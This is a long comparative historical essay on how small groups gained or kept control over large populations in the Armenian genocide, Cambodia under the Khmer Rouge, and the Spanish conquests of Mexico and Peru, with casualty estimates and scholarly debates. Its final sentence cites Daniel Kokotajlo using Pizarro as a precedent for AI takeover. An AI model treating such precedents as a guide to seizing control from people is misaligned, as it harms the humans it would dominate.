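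Such a small number of guards was enough because most of the able-bodied men were dead or in the army. Mothers with small children could not easily run, and many deportees believed at first that the government would resettle them. Those who escaped were in unfamiliar country, where villagers or tribesmen might hide, rob or kill them. Some families took in women and children, often by force, and made them convert to Islam.

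Deportees died of hunger and exhaustion on the road, but armed bands also killed them, attacking the convoys at places such as the Kemah gorge on the upper Euphrates. The Special Organization, a paramilitary force under the party and the war ministry, had recruited convicts from prisons and supplied many of these men. Kurdish tribesmen, local militias and some of the escorts also took part. Estimates of the Special Organization's strength go up to about 30,000, but many of its members were fighting the Russians.

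Middle East Forum's *Armenian Massacres* disputes the usual account of who did the killing and argues that historians confuse the Ottoman forces with one another. That may be fair, since gendarmes, tribal fighters and the Special Organization often operated in the same areas. But if the Special Organization killed fewer people than most historians think, other armed men must have killed more. The article also points out that every province already had at least one mobile regiment of gendarmes, as well as battalions that stayed in place. The government therefore did not have to create a new police force to empty the towns.

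### The Syrian camps

Kévorkian estimates that more than 800,000 deportees reached Syria and Mesopotamia. Mouradian (2016) draws on his work to describe three clusters of camps: one near Aleppo, another along the railway, including Ras al-Ayn, and a third down the Euphrates from Meskene to Der Zor. Many were little more than fields of makeshift tents. The officials in charge recruited some deportees as guards in return for food. It is hard to say how many people ran the whole system, and Perpetrator Studies Network's *The Concentration Camps of the Armenian Genocide* (2026), a notice of the first book devoted to the camps, calls their history largely understudied.

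Death figures for single camps can be unreliable. The Armenian Genocide Museum-Institute (2017) quotes eyewitnesses who reported 500 to 600 deaths a day at Ras al-Ayn, but gives a total of at most 14,000 deaths in four months, or fewer than 120 a day. The eyewitnesses were probably describing the worst days, or the total is much too low.

Ottoman officials had drawn up detailed guidelines for resettling the deported Armenians in Urfa, Zor and other districts. Kaiser, in *Rasulain and the Arada Steppe during the Armenian Genocide*, finds that in practice the deportees starved, were left in the desert or died in massacres. But the local governor, Ali Suad Bey, started some relief and settlement projects. In Aleppo, the authorities at first let local notables organise aid, as The New York Review of Books recounts, and churches supported thousands of people.

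By the spring of 1916 about half a million deportees were still alive, by Kévorkian's estimate. In Der Zor and Rakka some had begun to trade and earn a living, and officials complained about it to Constantinople. Akçam connects what followed to a rule that Armenians must not exceed 10 per cent of the population where they settled, which the government could no longer keep to because so many had survived deprivation. In March the authorities sped up the removal of people from Ras al-Ayn. That summer the government turned to direct killing, replacing Ali Suad with a governor who organised massacres around Der Zor. These killed close to 200,000 people between July and December.

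### Officials who refused

Ali Suad was one of several Ottoman officials who resisted the policy. Mehmed Celal Bey, the governor of Aleppo, objected to the deportations, and the government transferred him to Konya. There he delayed the departure of local Armenians and helped deportees passing through, until the government dismissed him in October 1915. Mazhar Bey, the governor of Ankara, later testified that a party representative had brought him a spoken order to kill the deportees. He refused and lost his post. In Lice, near Diyarbakir, the district governor Hüseyin Nesimi also refused, and men working for his superior murdered him.

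Faik Ali Bey had more success in Kütahya, where he protected several thousand Armenians and kept his position. Deporting a town required local officials to list the families, set a date and call out the gendarmes, so a governor could stop it by refusing to cooperate. But in most provinces the government could replace a governor who refused within weeks. Danish officials protected their Jewish neighbours for a few days, which was long enough to get them to Sweden, but most of Celal's deportees had no safe border within reach.

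### The work that remained

In both cases, organisers still had to control people until they died:

| Task | South West Africa | Ottoman Empire |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking resistance | An army with artillery | Conscription, disarmament, arrest of leaders |
| Removing people | Battle and pursuit | Officials and gendarmes in each town |
| Escorting them | Patrols behind the fleeing Herero | Gendarmes with each convoy |
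| Preventing return | Posts along the desert's edge | Gendarmes, camp guards |
| Dealing with survivors | Prison camps and forced labour | Further deportation and massacre |

Expelling people to die of thirst and hunger took fewer weapons and fewer men willing to kill at close range than killing them one at a time, and some participants could tell themselves that they were only moving people. A small escort or a line of guard posts could cause many more deaths than the same men could have caused by hand.

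The saving in total manpower was smaller. The war in South West Africa killed roughly four or five Herero and Nama for every soldier Germany sent, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 victims per attacker in Rwanda by Straus's count. Even that difference partly reflects who is counted, since the German figure leaves out dockers, drivers and African auxiliaries, and includes thousands of soldiers who mostly fought the Nama. The 4,000 men at the Waterberg caused far more deaths each, but only because many others had transported and supplied them.

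Nobody has a count of participants in the Armenian genocide comparable to Straus's. The escorts may have numbered in the low tens of thousands, but the deportations also needed soldiers, killing squads, telegraph clerks, railwaymen and officials in hundreds of towns. Neighbours and government commissions took over the deportees' houses and farms, and including looters would make the total far larger.

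The method also depended heavily on geography. The Omaheke desert was next to the battlefield, and the Ottoman government could send people to the edge of the Syrian desert. In well-watered farmland, organisers would have had to take away the food themselves and guard the stores, which is closer to what the Khmer Rouge later did in Cambodia. Even in the desert, deprivation was slower than shooting. A firing squad kills its victims in hours, but guards have to keep starving people away from food for weeks or months, during which a governor may feed them, a church may take them in, or they may find work in the nearest town.

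## Cambodia, 1975–1979: forced labour and hunger

The Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, caused the deaths of about a fifth of the population. They took control of the food because they had no desert to drive people into. Most of the dead were ethnic Khmer, like their rulers.

### How a small party won the war

In 1970 Lon Nol, a general with American support, overthrew Cambodia's head of state, Prince Norodom Sihanouk. Sihanouk formed a government in exile, and the Communist Party of Kampuchea, led by Pol Pot, fought in his name. North Vietnamese troops did much of the early fighting. Sihanouk's government had no real power inside the country but made the party look respectable, according to the *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018) of the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC). The ECCC, a tribunal that Cambodia set up with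 the United Nations, tried the party's surviving leaders.

American bombing brought the party recruits. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Khmer Rouge History* reports that half a million tons of bombs fell between January and August 1973, and that many people who had lost relatives joined the revolution. It repeats a claim that these raids may have killed 300,000 people. That is probably too high, because *The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline 2015) gives a range of only 50,000 to 250,000 excess deaths for the whole civil war. The 1973 raids came too late to explain most of the party's gains, since it already held about 85 per cent of the territory early that year.

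Historians often estimate that the army that took the capital, Phnom Penh, had just under 70,000 soldiers, in a country of about eight million people. The party was smaller, with a membership probably in the low tens of thousands, well under 1 per cent of the population. Both figures are rough. The leaders hid their identities and referred to the party only as "Angkar", the Organisation, so most Cambodians did not know who governed them.

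### From the cities to the cooperatives

On the morning of 17 April 1975, Khmer Rouge soldiers entered Phnom Penh and ordered everyone to leave at once. They told many residents that American planes were about to bomb the city and that people could soon come back. Within days they had forced perhaps two million people out of Phnom Penh and other cities. These people left behind their homes, their food stores and most of the people they knew. In the villages where they arrived, they depended on party officials, known as cadres, for shelter and rice.

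The party called them New People and the villagers Base People or Old People. At the Trapeang Thma dam in the north-west, New People could not hold leading positions and Base People watched over them, according to the ECCC's *Transcript of Appeal Judgment* (2022). The division gave some villagers a slightly better position to protect, and gave the party supervisors who were neither members nor soldiers.

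Nearly everyone had to work in a cooperative or on a building site. Between 20,000 and 40,000 people worked on the 1st January Dam at its busiest. At Trapeang Thma, workers had no rest days, and each unit's chief checked how much they had done. Cadres also restricted people's movements, broke up families and made people criticise themselves and one another at meetings.

### Control of food

The regime abolished money and markets, and in much of the country people had to eat in communal kitchens. Since they could not buy food or keep much of their own, whoever controlled the ration could punish them without a prison or a guard. The ECCC found that cadres at Trapeang Thma threatened workers who did not carry out their assignments with reduced rations or death. Hunger also left people with less strength to run away or fight.

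The judges found that people in Tram Kak, a district in the south-west, died from malnutrition, overwork and sickness, and that New People suffered most. But the leaders' plans depended on these people's labour, and starving them damaged the workforce. This makes the leaders' intent harder to judge than in the Armenian deportations.

Khieu Samphan, the regime's former head of state, argued on appeal that conditions beyond the authorities' control could have caused some of these deaths. The appeal judges rejected this. For example, they upheld a finding that those in charge of the 1st January Dam knew food and medicine were short and kept driving the workers. The tribunal treated such deaths as murder with *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in which someone foresees that people will probably die and continues anyway. The trial judges did not find that the leaders had made these deaths part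 of their common plan, but convicted them of aiding and abetting the murders because the leaders had encouraged cadres to carry out the party's policies zealously.

### The prisons

The party backed its control of rations with the threat of its network of "security centres". People who broke the rules first received warnings. According to PHDN, anyone who needed more than two got an "invitation", which meant certain death. The party's Central Committee had delegated the "right to smash" to lower ranks, so local officials could order many killings without waiting for approval from Phnom Penh.

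The best-known prison, S-21, occupied a former school in the capital. It mainly held party members and soldiers whom the leaders suspected of treason. Interrogators tortured almost all the prisoners, and the staff executed at least 11,742 of them. Ordinary people more often died in local prisons such as Kraing Ta Chan in Tram Kak, where guards executed some prisoners, most of them New People, as soon as they arrived. Many others disappeared. Their relatives had no lawful way to find out what had happened to them, and the tribunal found that this uncertainty helped keep people afraid.

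### How many died

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so demographers have to estimate its population in 1975 and 1979. In *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, the historian Ben Kiernan (2003) starts with 7.894 million people in April 1975, after the new regime had expelled about 150,000 Vietnamese. With slow natural growth, the population would have reached 8.21 million by January 1979. Other demographers, working back from a government count, estimated that it was 6.36 million, about 1.85 million fewer. Kiernan also added up separate estimates for ethnic and regional groups, which gave 1.671 million deaths. He concludes that between 1.671 and 1.871 million people died, or 21 to 24 per cent of the population.

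Heuveline points out that a range like this is only a collection of single best guesses. He identified 47 uncertain quantities, such as birth rates, migration and census errors, and let each vary at random within plausible limits. He then projected the population forward from 1962 and backward from 1998, and compared 10,000 combinations of the results.

| | Excess deaths | Violent deaths |
|---|---|---|
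| Kiernan | 1.67–1.87 million | no separate estimate |
| The tribunal's demographers | 1.75–2.2 million | 0.8–1.3 million |
| Heuveline, median | 1.90 million | 1.09 million |
| Heuveline, 95% interval | 1.20–2.76 million | 0.73–1.46 million |

The tribunal demographers' figures come from Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010). Kiernan's range is surely too narrow, because Heuveline calculates that the 1975 population is uncertain by more than a million. But Heuveline's median is close to the top of that range and equals 21 per cent of the people at risk. He puts the probability that the toll exceeded three million at less than 1 per cent. The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge claimed 3.3 million, which it reached by adding up reports from across the country without removing duplicates.

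By Heuveline's median estimates, violence caused about 57 per cent of the excess deaths, and hunger, disease and overwork caused most of the rest. He separated violent deaths from the others by comparing the age and sex of the dead with the pattern expected when hunger and disease raise mortality. Men made up more than 80 per cent of the violent deaths. The method is indirect, and "violent" includes deaths in fighting as well as executions. An earlier study based on interviews with survivors implies a lower share of 39 to 45 per cent, but many relatives did not know how a missing person had died.

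Researchers from the Documentation Center of Cambodia mapped about 20,000 mass graves, mostly near prisons, and estimated that they held 1.1 million bodies. This total nearly matches Heuveline's median for violent deaths but is weak evidence for it. Kiernan objects that nobody had exhumed all the graves or established how the people in them died, and that some graves in Pursat province held victims of hunger and disease.

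The regime was in power for 1,361 days, so 1.9 million deaths average about 1,400 a day. That is well below the rates in Rwanda (about 5,000) and at the peak of the Holocaust (up to 14,700). The Khmer Rouge killed more people than the organisers of the Rwandan genocide did, but over more than three and a half years.

### Which deaths count as genocide

*Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?* (2015), a news feature, notes that most people in Cambodia and abroad regard the whole catastrophe as genocide. Because the Genocide Convention leaves out political groups, some scholars argue that the Khmer Rouge set out to destroy the Khmer nation "in part", as the Convention puts it. This argument stretches the legal definition a long way, because the intent must be to destroy the group "as such". The leaders killed most of their Khmer victims as supposed enemies of the revolution, and they wanted a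 purely Khmer society.

The tribunal's genocide charges covered only the direct killing of two minorities, the Muslim Cham and the Vietnamese. In the autumn of 1975, some Cham communities rebelled against restrictions on their religion. The regime scattered them among Khmer villages, forced them to eat pork and banned their language. In 1978 cadres took people to a prison in the village of Trea and checked whether they were Cham. They executed those who were and released the others, which is strong evidence that they were killing people for being Cham.

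The regime expelled most of the Vietnamese by the end of 1976 and, from April 1977, set out to destroy those who remained. Local officials drew up lists and biographies. They believed children inherited Vietnamese ethnicity from their mother, so in mixed families they targeted a Vietnamese mother and her children but spared a Khmer father.

The trial judges found that the Khmer Rouge had committed genocide against both the Cham and the Vietnamese. They convicted Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, on both counts, though in the case of the Cham only for failing as a superior to prevent or punish the killing. They convicted Khieu Samphan of genocide against the Vietnamese alone. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on the ECCC* (2022) explains that Nuon Chea died in 2019 before the court could decide his appeal, so Khieu Samphan's conviction, upheld in 2022, is the court's only genocide conviction to survive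 an appeal. In the same judgment, the ECCC upheld findings that the killings of Cham amounted to extermination, a crime against humanity that involves killing on a massive scale but not necessarily killing a whole group.

Kiernan estimates that about 90,000 Cham died, 36 per cent of their population and roughly twice the death rate of the Khmer majority. Other estimates range from 11,000 to more than 500,000, mainly because scholars disagree about how many Cham there were in 1975. Kiernan starts from a population of about 250,000, which fits earlier counts that put the Cham at around 3 per cent of Cambodia's population. The highest estimate assumes 10 per cent, but he finds no documents to support that. Perhaps 20,000 Vietnamese also died, which would bring the two groups to about 6 per cent of all the deaths. The remaining deaths fall outside the tribunal's findings of genocide, though many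 were crimes against humanity.

### How so few controlled so many

If the army had about 70,000 soldiers, about 27 people died per soldier, compared with fewer than three per attacker in Rwanda. The soldier count leaves out many participants, including village militiamen, unit chiefs and the Base People who watched their neighbours. Even so, the Khmer Rouge did not need to recruit attackers in every village on the Rwandan scale, because they could kill slowly and had taken away most people's means of resisting.

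The evacuations had separated city people from anyone they might have trusted. The Cham rebellions of 1975 began in communities that were still living together, and the regime responded by breaking them up. After that, a person who wanted to resist had to find allies among strangers who might report them, with little food and no obvious place to go. Heuveline notes that leaving the country was extremely difficult. The population also grew its own rice and built the dams, so a few armed people could live off the labour of the many people they controlled.

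### The purges and the Vietnamese invasion

This system depended on the cadres in each region, and the leaders did not trust them. The researcher Craig Etcheson, cited in the reference series Country Studies, counted six factions in the party on the eve of its victory, including communists who had spent years in Hanoi. From 1976 Pol Pot's group began removing its rivals. The tribunal names six secretaries of the zones, the country's largest administrative divisions, who shared in the leaders' plan. By mid-1978 the party had arrested three of them, and a fourth, Sao Phim of the East Zone, had killed himself.

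The purges reached far below the party leadership. The workers who built Kampong Chhnang airfield were soldiers, and the party gave the most dangerous jobs to men from the East Zone or from divisions whose commanders it considered traitors. In 1978 it sent troops into the East Zone, which borders Vietnam, and carried out some of the worst massacres of the period. Some of the zone's surviving officials fled to Vietnam and came back with the invading army.

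The purges left the leaders more vulnerable in their war with Vietnam, because they had killed or imprisoned experienced commanders and given the survivors good reason to change sides. One could still read the purges as a sign of strength, since the leaders destroyed much of their own organisation and no internal revolt brought them down. Vietnam launched a full invasion in late December 1978 and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. The staff of S-21 left so quickly that they abandoned the prison's records, and Nuon Chea later scolded the prison's director for this.

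The Khmer Rouge had subdued hungry, unarmed civilians by controlling food, but this was little use against a foreign army that brought its own supplies. The regime had held the country for less than four years. Its remaining forces fought on near the Thai border into the 1990s without regaining power.

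## Mexico, 1519–1521: Cortés and his Indigenous allies

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the last Aztec emperor surrendered on 13 August 1521. The Khmer Rouge needed an army of nearly 70,000 to take over a country of eight million. Central Mexico also had millions of inhabitants, but most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs were from Mexico.

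The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three city-states, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan. They took tribute from many others but usually let them keep their own rulers and warriors, so a subject city could change sides as a unit. The Mexica lived in Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake, with causeways to the shore.

Historians disagree even about the number of Spaniards. Matthew Restall, a leading critic of the traditional story, writes that 450 men left Cuba with Cortés and that 3,000 conquistadors took part in all. *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés* (Grunberg 2022), a hostile review of one of Restall's books, puts the figures at almost 600 and about 2,100. On either count, most of the Spaniards joined after Cortés left Cuba.

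The strengths below are approximate, and most go back to Spanish eyewitnesses, who estimated more often than they counted.

| Stage | Spaniards | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| March inland, August 1519 | 300 | 50 warriors, or hundreds with porters | – |
| War with Tlaxcala, September 1519 | 250 by the end | under 100 warriors, 200 porters | 10,000 in one night attack |
| Entry into Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | 250–500 | 2,000 | a city of 60,000–250,000 people |
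| Attack on Narváez, May 1520 | under 300 | up to 200 | 900 Spaniards |
| Flight from Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | over 1,000 | several thousand | unknown |
| Siege, May–August 1521 | 900–1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | unknown |

### From the coast to Tlaxcala

Cortés had sailed without permission from the governor of Cuba, so he needed a success to win over the king. He founded the town of Vera Cruz, sent one ship to Spain to plead his case, and scuttled the others so that his men could not leave. The Totonacs, a coastal people who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, became his first allies. According to HistoryNet, only 50 Totonac warriors joined the march inland.

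The route led through Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. Aztec allies surrounded it, and according to Walker, an Aztec blockade cut off its supply of cotton and salt. The Tlaxcalan army fought the Spaniards for several weeks. Hassig argues in *Xicotencatl* that the Tlaxcalans were winning. They had killed almost a fifth of the Spaniards and wounded nearly all the rest, and the survivors were running out of food and ammunition.

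Hassig explains the peace largely by a rivalry inside Tlaxcala. Xicotencatl the Younger, who commanded the army, wanted to go on fighting, but Maxixcatl, who ruled the province with the main market, wanted an alliance. The council of rulers was worried about its heavy losses and had seen how useful even a few Spaniards could be alongside a large Tlaxcalan army, so it ordered a halt. When Xicotencatl refused, Maxixcatl's troops withdrew and left him with too few men.

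Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, puts more weight on fear. Cortés reported burning more than ten villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, and wrote that the Tlaxcalans submitted to save their homes and families. He had a motive to describe the agreement to the king as submission, but the raids would have strengthened Maxixcatl's argument whatever the Tlaxcalans thought they were agreeing to.

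The new allies went first to Cholula, a city that had switched sides from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs a year or two earlier. Cortés massacred its nobles, and a new ruler took the throne. According to Spanish accounts, he had discovered a plot involving a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence of such an army and points out that Cholula was not on the way to Tenochtitlan. He thinks the Tlaxcalans steered Cortés there to test him and to recover a lost ally, which would mean the Spaniards were already fighting on Tlaxcala's behalf.

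### The captive emperor and the second Spanish army

The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519. Townsend thinks Moctezuma had tried to have them killed while they were still far away. Near his capital, he could not risk a battle, because even a victory might have brought enormous losses, and his subjects obeyed him partly out of respect for Aztec strength.

A more famous explanation is that Moctezuma took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return from the east. Townsend finds no trace of such a promise before the conquest, and the full story first appears in the 1560s. Grunberg replies that Indigenous sources confirm the story and that belief that the Spaniards were gods weakened resistance at first. But those sources were written decades later, and Cortés himself never claimed that anyone thought he was a god.

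Cortés wrote that he arrested Moctezuma within about a week of reaching Tenochtitlan and then ruled the empire through him for more than five months. Townsend, building on work by the historian Francis Brooks, dates the arrest to April 1520. During the supposed five months of control, Cortés sent nobody news of his success, and one of his captains recalled that the men could not go a musket-shot from their quarters without permission. A later chronicler wrote that the captivity lasted 80 days, which fits an arrest in April, since Moctezuma died around the end of June.

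Cortés also had a legal reason to claim an early surrender. The king could annex a territory only if it submitted willingly or lost a just war, and if Moctezuma had already submitted, the later uprising was treason. Grunberg cites many witnesses to the imprisonment, which Restall thinks never took place. Their testimony makes it hard to deny but doesn't establish when it happened. If Townsend is right, Cortés held the emperor for less than three months before the city's people drove the Spaniards out, and seizing a ruler gave Cortés much less control than he claimed.

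In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés left a garrison in the capital, marched to the coast and defeated Narváez in a night attack. Most of the defeated men then joined him, roughly tripling the size of his expedition.

Meanwhile the garrison had massacred people at a religious festival, and the city's residents had revolted and stopped feeding the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in captivity, though how he died is still disputed. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to escape along a causeway. Townsend puts the dead at 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans, while Hassig gives more than 865 Spaniards. The American Historical Association's *Some interpretive ideas* says that Cortés lost two thirds of his men. He had more Spaniards at the start of this fight than at the siege a year later, and he had horses,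 steel and guns.

### Tlaxcala's terms, and smallpox

The survivors headed for Tlaxcala, which could easily have killed them. Fitch (2004) recounts in *The reconquest of Mexico* that at first they had to buy food and water with the gold they had carried out. Xicotencatl argued for ending the alliance. The council kept it but asked for more in return, and according to Hassig demanded lordship over Cholula and two other cities.

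The archaeologist David Carballo explains these hopes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). A dominant city in central Mexico taxed the others but did not try to control their politics or religion. The Tlaxcalans therefore expected to become a leading power in the old system and had little reason to foresee the more direct rule that Spain was beginning to impose elsewhere.

Smallpox had arrived with Narváez's expedition, and by the autumn it had spread through Tenochtitlan. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, within months of when he took power. *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*, a post on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, claims that the disease killed 40 per cent of Mexico's population in a year, but nobody counted the dead. Most Spaniards had probably caught smallpox as children and were immune.

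The epidemic also killed Maxixcatl, who had done the most to keep Tlaxcala on Cortés's side, and his province passed to a boy of twelve or thirteen. Because the disease struck both the Mexica and the allies, Townsend doubts that it decided the war. That seems right for the open campaign, but the disease may have hurt the defenders more during the siege, when they were hungry and crowded together on an island while sick or exhausted allies could go home.

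In late December 1520 Cortés marched back towards the lake. Texcoco, the second most powerful city of the empire, was divided between a ruler who supported Tenochtitlan and a rival, Ixtlilxochitl, who joined the Spaniards. *The Spanish-Mexica War*, a chapter by Carballo, treats the alliance with Texcoco as the most important of the later alliances. It gave Cortés troops, food and a base on the shore from which he could launch ships.

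### The siege

At a muster on 28 April 1521, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. He also had 18 cannon and 13 brigantines, small sailing ships that could carry guns. Tlaxcalans had cut and shaped the timber for the ships, and porters had carried it over the mountains.

The size of the allied force is much less certain. Chroniclers reported 60,000 men in one Tlaxcalan army, and estimates for all the allies usually run from 80,000 to 200,000. Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers. With about 900 Spaniards, that means at least roughly 90,000 allies, which is near the bottom of the usual range. The top of the range would match Straus's estimate of how many people joined attacks in Rwanda. These estimates support only a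 rough ratio, probably about a hundred allies for every Spaniard.

Just before the fighting began, Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged for deserting. Hassig doubts the charge because other allied leaders came and went without punishment. He suspects that Cortés and a Tlaxcalan rival wanted to get rid of Xicotencatl. Tlaxcala accepted the execution and stayed in the war.

The siege began in late May. The brigantines scattered the canoes that had protected and supplied the city, while the attackers fought along the causeways. The Mexica adapted quickly. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two of the brigantines into shallow water and captured them. They also took a cannon, but they had no powder for it, so they sank it in the lake.

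On 30 June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company by Restall's estimate, and executed them on the main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies then went home. Restall says they returned in July, when hunger and disease had weakened the defenders and forced them back into one district. Townsend stresses that a ship had just reached Vera Cruz with powder and crossbows. In both accounts, the allies were judging who would win, and Cortés could not finish the siege without them.

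The attackers then destroyed much of the city house by house until Cuauhtemoc, the last emperor, surrendered. Estimates of the number killed in the whole campaign range from about 100,000 to 240,000. Restall calls it a genocidal war, but Grunberg objects that massacres were common in the wars of the time. Whether it was genocide under the Genocide Convention would depend on whether Cortés meant to destroy the Mexica as a people. He seems to have wanted subjects who would pay tribute, though he was prepared to kill a great many people to get them.

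### Supplies and interpreters

The mailing-list post *The Abandonment of the Amerindian allies and the new plan* quotes the anthropologist Eric Wolf on what the allies contributed. They supplied most of the infantry and manned the canoes that protected the brigantines. They carried and cooked the army's food, kept the road to the coast open, and policed captured towns. Carballo adds that they knew the country and how its armies fought. Without this help, the Spaniards would have had to use many of their 900 men as porters and guards.

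Cortés depended on two interpreters to make these alliances. Malintzin, an Indigenous woman whom the Spaniards called doña Marina, spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck, translated her Maya into Spanish. Grunberg warns that a speech could change considerably in translation, and few historians trust the version of Moctezuma's welcome that Cortés sent to the king.

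But the interpreters were accurate enough for bargaining. Cortés soon learned through them that the Aztecs forced other cities to pay tribute and that many of these cities hated them for it. Moctezuma's painters recorded the Spaniards' ships, men and horses, and his messengers reported on every stage of their march. But his advisers could find nothing in their books about where the Spaniards had come from, and he had no way to learn how many more might follow.

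### Weapons or allies

Townsend thinks technology decided the war. A Mexican archer could shoot six times in the time a Spaniard took to fire once, but arrows seldom got through metal armour, while bullets and crossbow bolts went through cotton armour. On open ground, three horses could turn a fight the Spaniards were losing into a rout of their enemies. Townsend considers ships the most important advantage. Seven vessels brought men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more came in early 1521, so Cortés could replace his losses.

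In *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, Hassig explains how Spanish weapons and Indigenous allies worked together. Mexican armies tried to break through the enemy's line and attack it from the side, which was hard when both sides had the same arms. Spanish horsemen and guns could open a gap, but it took thousands of allied warriors to exploit it. Hassig concludes that the war was mainly a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards turned to their own advantage.

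The two historians disagree less than this suggests. Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but argues that Spanish weapons and reinforcements persuaded those allies to stay. The record supports the view that the Spaniards and their allies needed each other, since the Spaniards lost badly in Tenochtitlan in 1520 and the Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades without threatening the city.

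Townsend also holds that some European expedition was bound to conquer the Aztecs sooner or later, though one case cannot prove that. Even if she is right, conquest was inevitable because Spain could keep sending ships and people, and we can infer little from that about what 500 men could do by themselves.

### An Indigenous war with a Spanish outcome

Restall goes further than Hassig. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. According to Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), he sometimes attacks straw men, because earlier historians had already debunked many of the old myths.

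He has good reason to look past the Spanish version. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* notes that the conquistadors' petitions for rewards deliberately understated the native forces. The Tlaxcalans' own pictorial account shows native warriors rescuing the wounded Cortés during the siege, which Cortés left out of his letters. But the Tlaxcalans wanted rewards too, so neither side's claims about its own importance can be taken at face value.

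Grunberg accepts that the allies and smallpox mattered, but argues that Cortés placed himself above the alliance by making the final decisions and claiming to represent a new legitimate authority, the Spanish king. The hanging of Xicotencatl supports this view. The allies supplied nearly all the soldiers but did not control the result. They were separate cities with separate quarrels, and many of them dealt directly with Cortés, so no Indigenous ruler had a position comparable to his. Hassig also thinks they realised too late that he was not simply another party to their old wars.

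### Making the rule real

Spanish control was weak in August 1521. About 1,000 Spaniards were present at the surrender, and Restall considers Texcoco and Tlaxcala to have been better placed than the Spaniards to dominate the region then. The Spaniards held Cuauhtemoc captive until Cortés had him hanged in 1525. They took over the top of the old tribute system and gave leading conquistadors the right to collect tribute and labour from particular towns, most of which kept their own rulers. This indirect rule allowed a small number of Spaniards to draw on a large population while more settlers arrived.

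The Spaniards also kept relying on Indigenous armies. Restall counts another 26 years of campaigns in and around the former empire, in which Nahuas (speakers of Nahuatl) and other Mesoamericans still outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside. The American Historical Association says that conquering what became New Spain took the rest of the century. By then epidemics had killed much of the population, which made organised resistance harder.

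Daily life changed slowly at first. One of the first friars recalled that for five years hardly anyone paid attention to the missionaries. When Cortés ordered noble families to send their sons to the friars' school, many sent servants instead.

Tlaxcala kept much of its self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its men fought for Spain from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. But it had to keep defending its privileges. Later in the century the historian Diego Muñoz Camargo sailed to Spain to present King Philip II with a history of the Tlaxcalans that stressed their loyalty. An illustration of Cortés's arrival in 1519 shows local people bringing him turkeys but leaves out the fighting.

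## Peru, 1532–1572: a captured emperor and a divided empire

Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa on 16 November 1532 with 168 men, about a third as many as Cortés had landed with in Mexico. Unlike Cortés when he entered the Aztec capital, Pizarro had almost no local allies yet, and most of his later allies joined him after the capture.

The Inca Empire ran along the Andes from southern Colombia to central Chile. Nobody counted its people, and population estimates vary widely. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) suggests perhaps 10 million. Subjects paid taxes in labour, which filled state storehouses along a network of roads. Archaeologists have found the remains of 1,069 storehouses at Hatun Xauxa, a provincial centre in the central highlands (Perales Munguía, 2016, *Periplos europeos tempranos y fiestas andinas*). The stores fed Inca armies on the march and, later, Spanish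 ones.

Most of the empire was less than a century old, and the Incas had resettled many conquered people far from home. The emperor Huayna Capac moved groups of Cañari and Chachapoya, two northern peoples who had resisted conquest, to the area around the capital, Cusco.

### An epidemic and a war of succession

Huayna Capac died in the north in the mid to late 1520s, and his chosen heir died at about the same time. Historians usually blame smallpox, which could have spread ahead of the Spaniards, but no eyewitness wrote down the symptoms. Sheppard recounts in *The Inca Civil War* that the throne passed to Huascar, a 31-year-old son in Cusco, while his half-brother Atahualpa, who had been on campaign with their father, stayed in Quito. Pease, in *Los ultimos incas del Cuzco*, describes the conflict that followed as one between groups backing rival candidates. In April 1532 Atahualpa's generals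 captured Huascar near Cusco.

Atahualpa now had the strongest armies in the Andes, but many of his subjects regarded him as a usurper, and he had taken harsh reprisals against the Cañari and Chachapoya during his advance south. The Spaniards had learned the most useful part of local politics, though Lakeman writes that they had almost no understanding of it. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey 2019) shows from the earliest eyewitness accounts that coastal lords and Inca messengers had told Pizarro about the war, and that he knew Huascar was the acknowledged ruler.

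### The ambush

Pizarro and Atahualpa had been exchanging messages for weeks before they met at Cajamarca. On 15 November, Spanish horsemen visited Atahualpa's camp outside the town with gifts and an offer to fight his enemies. He served them maize beer, which to the Incas meant that the strangers were now his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. Covey argues that this meeting was not a battle, although Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) made it famous as one that showed European superiority. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later used Pizarro as a precedent for AI takeover.

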